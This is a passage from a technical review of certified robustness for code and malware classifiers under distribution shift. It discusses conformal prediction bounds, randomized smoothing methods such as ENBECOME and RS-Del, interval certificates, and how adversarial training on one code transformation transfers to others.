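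*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for conformal prediction. This method returns a set of labels, such as {`string`, `number`}, that contains the correct label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. In the paper's model of a shift, every example may move by a small distance ε, and a share ρ of the examples may change into anything. Unseen constructs can fall within that share.

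In the worst case, the small movements lower the coverage by some amount and the arbitrary changes lower it by a further ρ. With ε = 0 and ρ = 3%, a coverage of 67% could fall to 64%, slightly below the 65.0% in the table. The worst case is lower because it replaces only examples that the method had handled correctly, whereas the mixture above replaces correct and incorrect examples at the same rate.

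Their result also suggests a correction. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the same model to planning, describes it as raising the coverage target by ρ and adding a margin for ε. To keep 90% coverage when 3% of programs may be arbitrary, one aims for 93% on the calibration data, which makes the label sets larger. Once ρ reaches 10%, no target below 100% is high enough. The 90% is an average over all programs, so coverage could still be zero on those with unseen constructs.

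### Guarantees on accuracy under distribution shift

Some certificates cover a whole distribution of inputs. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves lower bounds on accuracy for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the original.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing examples from one with examples from the other. A ball of radius ε around the original distribution contains every distribution within distance ε of it. Because the distance is an average, a distribution in the ball can differ from the original by many small changes or a few large ones. In a set of 100 images, changing ten by two units each gives an average change of 0.2, and so does changing a single image by 20 units.

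Their classifier applies a random transformation to each input before labelling it, so two similar inputs often lead to the same randomised version. The proof needs a function ψ that limits how different the two sets of randomised versions can be. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the total variation between their random versions must be at most ψ(d). (Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common.) The classifier's expected accuracy on the two inputs then differs by at most ψ(d). Since ψ is concave, averaging over all pairs gives

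$$\big|\,\text{accuracy on } D - \text{accuracy on } \tilde{D}\,\big| \;\le\; \psi(\varepsilon)$$

where D is the original distribution and $\tilde{D}$ is any distribution in the ball. For changes in brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues use uniform noise of width a, for which ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1). A shift of one twentieth of the noise width can therefore cost at most five points of accuracy. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

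The distance between two images is defined as the size of the smallest transformation that turns one into the other, or as infinite if no transformation does. If the same rule is applied to code, with the edits in Δ(x) as the transformations, a program with an unseen construct is infinitely far from every program in the original distribution. If even one program in a million in the shifted distribution contains such a construct, the average distance is infinite, so the shifted distribution lies outside every ball of finite radius and the theorem gives no bound.

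Choosing a distance that is always finite instead, such as the number of changed nodes in the syntax tree, doesn't help if the random edits never add or remove a template literal. In that case, the random versions of the two `makeId` functions have no program in common, so their total variation is 1. Because ψ is concave, the certificate must then allow accuracy to fall by at least p, so the accuracy it guarantees is at most R − p. The simple bound for mixed data guarantees slightly more.

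Kumar and colleagues preferred the Wasserstein distance to divergences, a family of measures that compare the probabilities two distributions give to the same inputs. They argue that divergences become infinite or reach their maximum when the two distributions have different supports. But total variation, one of their examples, reaches its maximum only if the supports don't overlap at all. Between P and the mixture Q, the total variation is just p, or 3%.

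Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which also reaches its maximum of 1 only when the supports are completely disjoint. For p = 3%, the distance between P and Q is about 0.12, so their certificate does apply to a small share of unseen constructs. If the classifier has an error rate e on P, their bound on its error rate on Q simplifies to

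$$e + 2\sqrt{p(1-p)\,e(1-e)} + p(1-2e)$$

This gives about 4.2% for the classifier with a 0.1% error rate and about 50% for the one with a 33% error rate. The simpler calculation gave 3.1% and 35.0%. The Hellinger bound is looser because it also allows for familiar programs that the classifier gets wrong becoming more common. It is the safer choice for someone who doubts that the rest of the programs in use still follow P.

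Newer work still has to assume some limit on the shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) assumes the test distribution lies within a Wasserstein ball around the calibration data, and uses a stricter version of the distance in which no example may move further than the ball's radius.

### What domain adaptation theory adds

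Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution and then have to work on another. Its classical inequality has the form

$$\text{error on } Q \;\le\; \text{error on } P + \text{distance}(P, Q) + \lambda$$

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen kind can achieve on both distributions. The bound includes it because the two distributions might require incompatible rules. Gokavarapu and colleagues note that an extra term like this cannot be identified from unlabelled data and may be as hard to determine as the learning problem itself. We can use unlabelled programs to measure how often functions return template literals, but not to check whether a rule learned from older code gives those functions the right type.

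One attempt to avoid the extra term assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. The resulting bound is the error on P plus ρL, where ρ is a Wasserstein distance and L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes. But the proof has a gap, because it compares the losses at two inputs as though both had the same distribution of labels.

A constant classifier that always predicts `string` never changes its output, so L is zero and the bound implies that no such shift can raise its error. But if P contains only functions that return strings and Q only functions that return numbers, its error rises from 0% to 100%. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by making the distance between two examples infinite whenever their labels differ.

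### Can training for invariance do harm?

Robust training could also affect the unknown u, which we have so far assumed it leaves unchanged. Training a model to ignore certain differences could make it worse at noticing differences that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue that neural networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to many relevant ones. They found this in networks without special robustness training and partly attribute it to cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

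*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* found more of this problem in robust image models. It measured the problem by changing MNIST digits until people read them as a different digit, for instance by altering 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. When the changes affected only a few pixels, an undefended network agreed with people's new labels on 80% of the successfully altered images. Five defended models agreed on 27% to 58%, although the defences of two of them did not cover this kind of change.

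*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* examined a model proven to keep the test label on at least 87% of images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, the model's labels matched people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 that a researcher altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that no change of that size could alter the correct label.

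The equivalent mistake in code is to include in Δ(x) an edit that changes the correct label. For example, replacing a constant can change the label if the constant sets a buffer's size. Adversarial training on such edits rewards a vulnerability detector for giving the original label, so it may learn to ignore buffer sizes.

Careful checking can remove some of these edits, but the image researchers prove there is no general shortcut. If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, it would solve the classification task, because any input could be given the label of its nearest labelled example. Similarly, listing exactly which edits preserve a program's label would require knowing a great deal about how to label programs.

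The harm matters for unseen constructs if it extends beyond Δ(x), as it did in the digit experiments. Models trained to resist changes of 0.2 per pixel were worse than an undefended model at detecting label-changing edits of 0.3 or more. But a model trained to resist changes of 0.3 had very little robustness at 0.4, so the benefit did not extend in the same way.

These experiments used images, so they show only that such harm is possible. One could test for it in code by training two vulnerability detectors, one with constant substitution and one without, and comparing them on pairs of functions that differ only in a buffer size that determines whether the function is vulnerable.

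Making Δ(x) more expressive carries a related risk. Suppose the training programs contain no template literals, and someone adds an edit that inserts them as dead code. Template literals now appear in training but never affect the correct label, so the model may learn to ignore them, even when a function returns one. Some of the added examples should therefore use template literals in a way that determines the label.

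Some evidence suggests that robust training can also improve what a model learns. Ordinary image models commonly represent two inputs with different correct labels in nearly the same way. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* cites 2019 work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to make a robust model do this. Their finding is compatible with the digit experiments, which studied final predictions rather than internal representations. If robust models keep more of the relevant information, they might also cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

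For code, robust training could raise u for some constructs and lower it for others. A model that has learned not to rely on variable names must use the program's structure, and structural rules may transfer better to new projects. But in the template-literal version of `makeId`, the structure is unfamiliar and the names are still informative. An ordinary model might predict `string` from `prefix` or from the function's name, while a robust model has learned to give those clues little weight. Finding out which effect occurs requires testing ordinary and robust versions of the same model on constructs that neither has seen.

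## Certified classifiers for code

Researchers have certified source code classifiers against the renaming of a few identifiers, and classifiers of Windows executables against edits to a limited number of bytes. A related method lets developers write their own list of text edits, but it was designed for natural language.

### Turning a vote into a radius

The certificates for source code and for executables both come from randomized smoothing. The procedure makes many random variants of the input, runs an existing classifier on each, and returns the most common label. An attacker who edits the input also changes some of the variants. If the edit can affect only a small share of them, it cannot change a label that has a large majority.

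Suppose a function has ten variable names. Each variant keeps one name, chosen at random, and replaces the other nine with random strings. A defect detector labels all 100 variants in a sample "defective". Other variants might get a different label, so the first step is to find a lower limit for the share of all possible variants that would get this one. At a confidence level of 99.9%, the limit is $0.001^{1/100}$, or 93.3%.

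If an attacker renames r of the ten variables, a variant is affected only if the one name it keeps is among those r, which happens with probability r/10. The share of votes for "defective" can therefore fall by at most r/10. After four renamings it is still at least 53.3%, so "defective" still wins. After five it could be as low as 43.3%, so the certified radius is four names.

| Votes for "defective" | Lower limit on the share | Certified radius |
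|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 93.3% | 4 names |
| 90 of 100 | 77.5% | 2 names |
| 80 of 100 | 65.4% | 1 name |
| 60 of 100 | 44% | none |

In the last row "defective" wins the vote, but the sample is too small to establish that it has a majority among all variants.

Li and colleagues call a certification method incomplete if it can fail to certify an input even when no attack exists. A complete method always determines whether an attack exists, but the problem is NP-complete, which has kept complete methods from scaling to networks of ordinary size.

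### ENBECOME and the renaming of identifiers

Han and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to source code in a system called ENBECOME. It needs no training and no access to the model's weights. For each of 100 variants, it picks 90% of the program's names at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, so that `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way, so the program stays valid and behaves the same.

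Changing one name everywhere it occurs counts as one unit of the radius, and the new name can be anything. The attack on the function with the dangling pointer renamed two parameters, so only a radius of at least 2 would rule it out. The certificate does not cover changes to operators, constants, calls or statements, whatever its radius.

In the general case a program has h names and each variant leaves k of them intact. Then r renamings can affect at most this share of the variants:

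$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

With k = 1 this is r/h, as in the example with ten names. (The paper introduces k as the number of names altered, but its proof works only if k is the number left intact.)

On defect detection with CodeBERT, three attack methods had an average success rate of 42.43% against the undefended model and 9.74% against ENBECOME. The paper's abstract reports a 0.29% loss of accuracy, but its results show a gain of that size, from 61.86% to 62.15%. In a separate test on 1,000 programs, accuracy did fall by 1.4 points. In every case the classifier mislabels more than a third of unmodified programs.

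One of the three attacks, CODA, targets program structure, and its success rate fell from 44.39% to 11.70%. Random renaming can thus disrupt some attacks that the certificate does not cover.

The mean certified radius was 1.63 names, in programs with 6.55 names on average. The certificate covered an average of 29% of each program's names. On clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, the mean radius was 2.39 out of 8.20 names.

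Han and colleagues also compared five models on defect detection, using one attack method. All five models date from before 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ENBECOME | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ENBECOME | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% | 63.10% | 79.11% | 25.46% | 1.43 |
| CodeBERT | 61.86% | 62.15% | 46.80% | 8.74% | 1.85 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20% | 63.61% | 77.88% | 13.32% | 1.61 |
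| StarCoder | 50.14% | 49.01% | 86.54% | 30.04% | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16% | 45.75% | 68.74% | 28.65% | 1.02 |

A classifier can have a respectable mean radius even when its accuracy is near random. On a task with two possible answers, StarCoder was right on only 49% of programs, yet its mean radius was larger than GraphCodeBERT's.

The proof also has two gaps. First, it assumes that two programs produce identical variants whenever every name that differs between them is altered. This holds if the alteration hides a name completely, as the random strings did in the example. But ENBECOME only edits characters, so an edited `CPUArchState` still looks nothing like an edited `inverse`. Second, the proof treats the model's answer as independent of which names stay intact, which can make the radius too large when the vote isn't unanimous. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate involves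 approximations, but expect any inaccuracies to be minor.

### A unanimous vote for the wrong label

Consider a slightly longer version of `makeId`, with four local names:

```javascript
function makeId(user, sep) {
  const prefix = "id";
  const label = user.name;
  return `${prefix}${sep}${label}`;
}
```

The correct return type is `string`. Suppose that no training program contained a template literal, and that the classifier treats the last line like a bare `return;` and predicts `void`. Here are two of the variants that ENBECOME might generate, each with one name left intact:

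```javascript
// prefix is intact
function makeId(usQr, sp) {
  const prefix = "id";
  const labxel = usQr.name;
  return `${prefix}${sp}${labxel}`;
}

// user is intact
function makeId(user, seKp) {
  const pefix = "id";
  const lZbel = user.name;
  return `${pefix}${seKp}${lZbel}`;
}
```

Both still return a template literal, as does every other variant, because changing names can't remove one. If the template literal alone causes the classifier's mistake, all 100 votes go to `void`, and the lower limit on its share is again 93.3%. Renaming one of the four variables can affect at most a quarter of the variants, so `void` keeps at least 68.3%, and the wrong label is certified with radius 1. Using 10,000 variants would only raise the lower limit to 99.9%.

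On a labelled test set, ENBECOME would withhold this certificate, because its algorithm abstains if the vote disagrees with the true label. A user can't run that check on a new program, and the rest of the calculation treats `void` exactly as it would treat `string`. The example illustrates Cullen and colleagues' point that wrong predictions can have certificates too.

Smoothing works better against adversarial renamings than against unseen constructs because random edits disrupt the renamings but leave the constructs intact. When Han and colleagues generated random variants of adversarial programs, the model usually labeled most of the variants correctly, since the edits had destroyed the particular names the attack depended on.

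If the classifier's prediction switches between `void` and `string` depending on the names, the votes will split and the radius will shrink or disappear, which could still serve as a warning. But the split measures only how much the prediction depends on names. A model that has learned to ignore names, as robust training encourages, would produce a more uniform vote whether its prediction is right or wrong.

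### RS-Del and edits to bytes

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies malware detectors that take an executable file as a sequence of bytes. To make a variant, the method deletes each byte independently with probability p. The base classifier is MalConv, a neural network for raw bytes, trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way.

Deletion alone is enough to certify other kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. With probability $p^r$, a variant has lost all r of them, and the same variant could just as well have come from the original file. If a label's share of the vote on the original is at least μ, its share on the edited file is at least

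$$\mu - 1 + p^r$$

The label is safe as long as this is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for insertions, deletions, and any mixture of r edits. With p = 99.5% and a unanimous vote from 4,000 variants, μ is at least 99.93% with 95% confidence, and the largest safe r is 137 bytes. Checking every file within even 128 edits would take more than $10^{308}$ classifier runs.

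They tested the method mainly on Sleipnir2, a collection of about 70,000 Windows files, half of them malicious.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Median share of file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 0.0093% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.0262% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.0555% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.2269% |

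At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector was correct and certified against 128 byte edits on 91% of the test files. The median radius equaled that of a unanimous vote, so the vote was unanimous or nearly unanimous on at least half the files. A larger radius therefore required more deletion, and accuracy dropped sharply at a deletion rate of 99.9%.

Another option is to favour one class. Huang and colleagues classified a file as malicious if it received at least 5% of the votes for that class, and recalibrated the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 bytes for benign files.

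In these tests, the detector certified some wrong labels even without an attack. With the vote threshold at one half, it missed 6.8% of the 6,905 malicious test files, or about 470. It abstained on about 0.2% of all test files, so it must have labeled more than 400 malicious files "benign" with a certified radius. The paper does not report how large those radii were or why the detector missed those files.

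Unlike ENBECOME's variants, these variants do not keep a construct intact. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, two neighbouring bytes have a 1 in 40,000 chance of both surviving, so hardly any machine instruction longer than one byte is left whole. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector still works with so few bytes because some signals survive deletion, such as the file's size and how often each byte value occurs, or because the same signal appears in many places.

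Those signals can also mislead. Suppose someone compresses a malicious program with an unfamiliar tool that unpacks the program at run time. Compression changes the byte frequencies of the whole file, and every variant is a random sample of the same compressed bytes. If their frequencies resemble those of benign installers in the training data, the classifier could label nearly all the variants "benign". Huang and colleagues did not test this case, but the result would be the same as with the template literal, caused by the file's byte frequencies instead of a surviving piece of syntax.

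### Certified radii and common rewrites

A minifier, a tool that shrinks JavaScript files before a website serves them, typically shortens every local name. In the defect-detection test, this would change 6.55 names in the average program, four times the mean certified radius. Replacing string concatenation with a template literal changes no names, so ENBECOME's certificate does not cover it at any radius.

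A limit on character edits, by contrast, can cover constructs that never appeared in training. Turning the concatenation in the original `makeId` into a template literal takes eight edits, three to replace the plus sign and the spaces around it, and five to add characters at the two ends. If someone built an RS-Del classifier for source code and it certified `string` with a radius of 8, the guarantee would cover the new version, even if no training program had contained a template literal.

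Such a radius is hard to get for a short function because it requires $p^8$ to be at least one half, which means deleting about 92% of the characters. The original `makeId` has 78 characters, so a typical variant would keep six or seven, and the base classifier would have to predict the return type from those.

The certificate would also cover edits that change the correct answer. Putting `!(` before the returned expression and `)` after it takes three edits and makes the function return a boolean. A classifier certified for `string` with a radius of 8 must still answer `string` for that version, which is wrong. Huang and colleagues point out the same problem in English, where "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word. For malware, they argue that including harmless or broken files in the neighbourhood only makes the certificate stronger than necessary. That is reasonable if the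 aim is to stop attackers, but it also requires the detector to keep calling a file malicious after a small edit has removed whatever made it harmful.

For executables, one can compare the radius with edits from published attacks. Huang and colleagues measured the median number of byte edits each attack made:

| Attack | What it changes | Median edits |
|---|---|---|
| HField | header fields that don't affect how the program runs | 17 bytes |
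| HDOS | an old header that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes |
| Disp | moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect | 17.2 KB |
| Slack | overwrites unused areas of the file | 34.7 KB |
| GAMMA | appends sections copied from benign files | 2.10 MB |

A radius of 137 bytes covers typical edits by the first two attacks, but Disp makes over 120 times as many edits and GAMMA about 15,000 times as many. GAMMA succeeded on 99.2% of the files from Sleipnir2 against the undefended detector, and on 54.1% against a version of RS-Del with a 97% deletion rate. On a second collection, VTFeed, GAMMA succeeded on 76.2% of the files against the undefended detector and on all 100 files against the same version of RS-Del.

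These attacks change a file without changing the program's behaviour, and ordinary development can change the file as much as they do. A new compiler version or an added library can easily alter thousands of bytes, so the certificate offers little assurance about the next release of the same program.

A successor method, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the input, because longer texts tolerate more deletion. The paper reports much larger certified regions on four natural-language tasks but does not evaluate the method on programs.

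### Intervals for programmable edits

Interval methods use arithmetic on ranges instead of a vote. A network turns each word or character into numbers. If a set of edits can move one of those numbers anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, the method passes that whole range through the network to calculate the range of possible outputs.

Suppose the score for `string`, the correct type, exceeds the score for every other type by at least $1 - 2u + v$, where $u$ depends on a parameter's name and $v$ on a constant. The allowed names give $u$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and the allowed constants give $v$ between −0.1 and 0.2. The lead is therefore at least 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1, which proves that the classifier predicts `string` for every combination without testing each one. This kind of certificate is deterministic, meaning that it holds with certainty rather than with a stated probability. But if the same arithmetic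 puts `void` ahead for every combination, it proves that the wrong label is stable.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) lets developers define the edits themselves. Each rule has a pattern that matches part of a string, a function that lists the permitted replacements, and a limit on how often the rule may apply. One specification in the paper allows up to two deletions of common words such as "the" and up to two synonym replacements.

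Intervals work only when edits keep the string's length unchanged, so the training method uses them only for substitutions and swaps, and searches for damaging insertions and deletions. The intervals can also be too wide, because they include inputs that no permitted edit produces. In one test that classified film reviews with two labels, training with intervals alone reduced ordinary accuracy from 77.0% to 58.8%. Combining intervals with an explicit search gave 70.2%.

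The combination made the models considerably more robust. With up to two swaps of neighbouring characters and two typing errors in the first 35 characters, the share of news articles classified correctly under every permitted edit rose from 60.1% to 86.8%. On film reviews with one edit of each kind, it rose from 23.0% to 48.7%. Zhang and colleagues measured these shares by running the model on every permitted version, so the results are exact, but they are not interval certificates. Exhaustive checking soon becomes impossible, because four deletions and one typing error allow about 20 billion versions of a 300-character text.

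The 2020 method does not work for recurrent networks, such as the LSTM in Bielik and Vechev's comparison. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains that these networks are harder to bound because each step feeds into the next. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended their method to recurrent networks in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021). The extension reuses calculations for strings that begin the same way, and they report high certified accuracy. According to Huang and colleagues, it is practical only for small sets of rules.

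For code, a developer could use such a rule to make Δ(x) include the rewrite from concatenation to template literal. Because this rewrite changes the length of the string, the 2020 method could not bound it with intervals and would have to search for its worst cases during training. The developer would also have to know in advance that template literals were missing.

### The data in these tests

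None of the papers on ENBECOME, RS-Del or interval-based training reports training a classifier on one period, project or language and testing it on another. Han and colleagues used four code data sets, but in separate evaluations of defect detection, clone detection and classification of programs by function. The 2020 interval experiments used news articles and film reviews.

RS-Del's test files came from the same sources as its training files, because Huang and colleagues split each collection at random. The benign files in one collection, Sleipnir2, all came from a single Windows 7 virtual machine with over 300 software packages installed. Another collection, VTFeed, consists of files submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal during two weeks in 2020. Malware changes over time, so a random split of two weeks' files doesn't show how well the detector would work on files from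 a year later.

Accuracy was quite different on the two collections even without such a shift. At a deletion rate of 99%, it was 98.1% on Sleipnir2 and 86.9% on VTFeed. The detector without smoothing had reached 98.9% on VTFeed. The median radius was 68 bytes on both collections.

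## Training on one set of code changes and testing on another

A certificate covers only a fixed set of changes, but robustness learned in training might extend to others. A classifier that has learned to ignore variable names may have come to rely on what the code does, and it might then also ignore dead code, even if its training programs contained none. Researchers can check this by training a classifier on programs altered in one way and testing it on programs altered in another. The second alteration lies outside the perturbation model, as an unseen construct would, but it preserves the label, so the right answer for every test program is still known.

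In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained six vulnerability detectors on one type of code change and tested them on others. They found that training on one change gave no protection against the others. Studies with stronger or more varied training have found some transfer, mostly between similar changes.

### Six detectors and eleven transformations

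The six detectors were UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which are language models that take a function as a sequence of tokens. Their developers had pre-trained them on large collections of code, and Risse and Böhme then trained them to detect vulnerabilities, using two data sets. CodeXGLUE has 26,400 C functions from the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, 45.6% of them labelled vulnerable. VulDeePecker has 61,600 C and C++ samples, of which 17,700 contain vulnerabilities. The score was accuracy on CodeXGLUE and F1 on VulDeePecker, where vulnerable samples are the minority.

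Ten of the transformations are simple edits:

- renaming all the parameters, or renaming the function
- reordering the parameters, or moving the function's body into a second function
- inserting code that never runs, a comment, white space, or a call to a new function that returns nothing
- inserting code from the training set as a comment
- removing all comments

The eleventh applies one of these ten, chosen at random, to each function.

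Let $M(A, B)$ be the score of a detector trained on data set A and tested on data set B. Write T and E for the ordinary training and test sets, and $T_k$ and $E_k$ for the same sets after transformation k. Risse and Böhme compare three scores with the ordinary score $M(T, E)$. The first is $M(T, E_k)$, where only the test programs change. The second is $M(T_k, E_k)$, where the same transformation changes both sets. The third is $M(T_k, E_j)$, where the training and test transformations differ, averaged over all pairs:

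$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j\neq k}\big[M(T_k,E_j)-M(T,E)\big]$$

With N = 11, there are 110 pairs for each combination of detector and data set. The table gives averages over the six detectors, with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training programs | Test programs | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 65.7 | 87.2 |
| ordinary | transformed | −2.5 | −4.3 |
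| transformed in the same way | transformed | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| transformed in a different way | transformed | −3.2 | −5.9 |

### What the percentages measure

Risse and Böhme report these results as percentages of the loss under ordinary training. Training on the tested transformation restored 69.0% of the lost accuracy on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. Training on a different transformation made the losses 30.2% larger on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. On CodeXGLUE, this means accuracy fell by 3.2 points instead of 2.5.

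The percentages also depend on the method of averaging. The 69.0% and the 30.2% are means of the percentages calculated separately for each of the six detectors. This method gives a lot of weight to detectors that had lost almost nothing. On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2.0 points, while GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less than they had with ordinary training. The same calculation on the published VulDeePecker figures gives about 91%, not 77.5%. Comparing the average losses directly gives increases of 28% on CodeXGLUE and 37% on VulDeePecker.

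The original losses are small because several transformations had hardly any effect. On CodeXGLUE, adding white space, renaming identifiers and removing comments each lowered scores by about one point or less. Depending on the detector, reordering the parameters lowered scores by 2.3 to 10.6 points, and adding a call to a new function lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1 points.

There is good evidence that training a detector on one code change doesn't protect it against another. On CodeXGLUE, all six detectors did at least slightly worse on a different change than they did when trained without any transformed programs, and on VulDeePecker four of the six did worse.

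### Why training on another change made things worse

The extra loss probably has a simpler cause than overfitting to a transformation. Risse and Böhme applied each transformation to every training program, so the retrained detectors never saw the originals. One can split a detector's total change in score into two parts:

$$M(T_k,E_j)-M(T,E) = \big[M(T_k,E_j)-M(T_k,E)\big] + \big[M(T_k,E)-M(T,E)\big]$$

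The first bracket measures how much transformation j lowers the retrained detector's performance. The second measures the loss from training only on altered programs, which would occur even if the test programs were ordinary. An appendix to the paper plots the first bracket for each transformation, and Risse and Böhme describe the results as very similar to those for ordinary training. This suggests that training on a different change left the detectors about as fragile as before, and that most of the extra loss is in the second bracket. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns more generally that badly balanced transformations in the training data can make a model worse on ordinary code.

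In a second version of the experiment, Risse and Böhme tested each transformation after applying a random choice of the other nine to the training functions. The detectors recovered part of the lost accuracy, but less than when they trained on the tested transformation itself. Risse and Böhme had expected this because some of their transformations are alike. For example, training on inserted comments partly prepares a detector for the test that inserts old code as a comment. The recovery could also come from the variety of the training data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. That would require leaving a whole family of transformations out of training, such as everything that inserts text.

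This result also qualifies the paper's broader conclusion that the benefit of augmentation "only applies to the specific transformations used during the training". That is true of training on a single transformation, but when the training used nine, some of the benefit carried over to a tenth transformation that was left out.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

In all these tests the correct label stays the same. Risse and Böhme also tested small edits that change it. They collected the repaired version of each vulnerable function in CodeXGLUE, which gave them 13,100 pairs. A detector that ignored the repair would give both versions the same label and be right about exactly one of them, for an accuracy of 50%.

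| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary test set | Accuracy, functions and their patches |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% |

Three detectors scored at or just above 50%, as one would expect if they mostly gave both versions of a function the same label. The other three did much worse. CodeBERT, at 29.4%, must have mislabelled both versions in at least 41% of the pairs. Four of the detectors labelled more than 80% of the patched functions vulnerable, although they had mislabelled only 3% to 21% of the ordinary sound functions. Something other than the flaw itself apparently led them to label the patched functions vulnerable, but the paper does not identify it.

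Wrong labels can't explain these scores. In a manual check of 100 functions labelled vulnerable, Risse and Böhme confirmed 68, rejected 23 and could not decide on 9. Random labelling errors would pull accuracy towards 50%, not down to 29%.

After training on the pairs, the detectors averaged 59.8% accuracy on new pairs but only 55.9% on the ordinary test set, compared with 65.7% on that set after ordinary training. Training on either version of the task transferred poorly to the other.

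A patch that fixes a vulnerability changes the code's label, so it falls outside every label-preserving perturbation model. Robustness training on label-preserving changes would therefore not teach a detector to respond to patches, and the digit experiments described earlier suggest that it could make the detector less responsive to them. Risse and Böhme did not run the patch test on detectors trained with transformed code, so their results do not show whether training a detector to be insensitive to edits also makes it less likely to detect a repair.

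### Longer sequences of the same changes

Robustness does carry over when the test combines changes the model was trained on. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to predict method names, applying one of eight transformations at a time, and then attacked them with sequences of five transformations from the same set. On one collection of Java code, the attack lowered the F1 score of an ordinary network that takes plain tokens from 32.3 to 9.8, and that of the adversarially trained network from 37.8 to 29.7. So the network did not need to be trained on the sequences themselves, which would have taken far more computation.

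Their experiments also show how much the training method matters. The next table gives each network's F1 score, averaged over four data sets, when an attacker may apply one transformation and uses gradients to choose any name it inserts.

| Training | Token network | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 19.7 | 22.2 |
| augmentation: one random transformed copy of each program | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| most damaging transformation, names chosen at random | 30.2 | 25.2 |
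| most damaging transformation, names chosen by gradient | 33.5 | 28.1 |

Plain augmentation improved the token network by about 4 points and did not improve code2seq. Full adversarial training improved the token network by about 14 points and code2seq by about 6. In the third row, the names used in training were random but the attacker's were not. The token network still kept most of the benefit, so training on a weak form of a change protected it fairly well against a stronger form.

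Risse and Böhme used a weak version of the weaker kind of training. They trained each detector on one altered copy of each program in place of the original, and chose the alteration without regard to how much it reduced the detector's accuracy. Their result therefore doesn't show whether worst-case training would transfer any better. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they tested only transformations the network had trained on. The obvious next experiment is to train against the worst of seven transformations and test on the eighth.

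### Transfer between attacks

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this, using training examples found by searching for damaging changes. It introduces an attack called Strike, which uses a language model to insert dead code, rewrite loops and conditionals, and reorder independent statements. If none of these changes fools the classifier, Strike then renames identifiers.

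They compared Strike with earlier attacks, including CODA, which borrows pieces of structure and names from programs with the opposite label, and ALERT, which only renames identifiers. For each attack, they fine-tuned three models on the original training data plus that attack's examples, then tested each model on the examples that every attack had produced from a separate set of programs. These are the results for vulnerability detection on Strike's examples.

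| Source of the extra training examples | Kinds of change | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | structure and names | 64.9% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| CODA | structure and names | 58.1% | 62.2% | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| ALERT | names only | 47.4% | 58.5% | 46.6% | 50.8% |

The more the training changes had in common with Strike's, the better the models did on average. Models trained on renamings alone scored 50.8%, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

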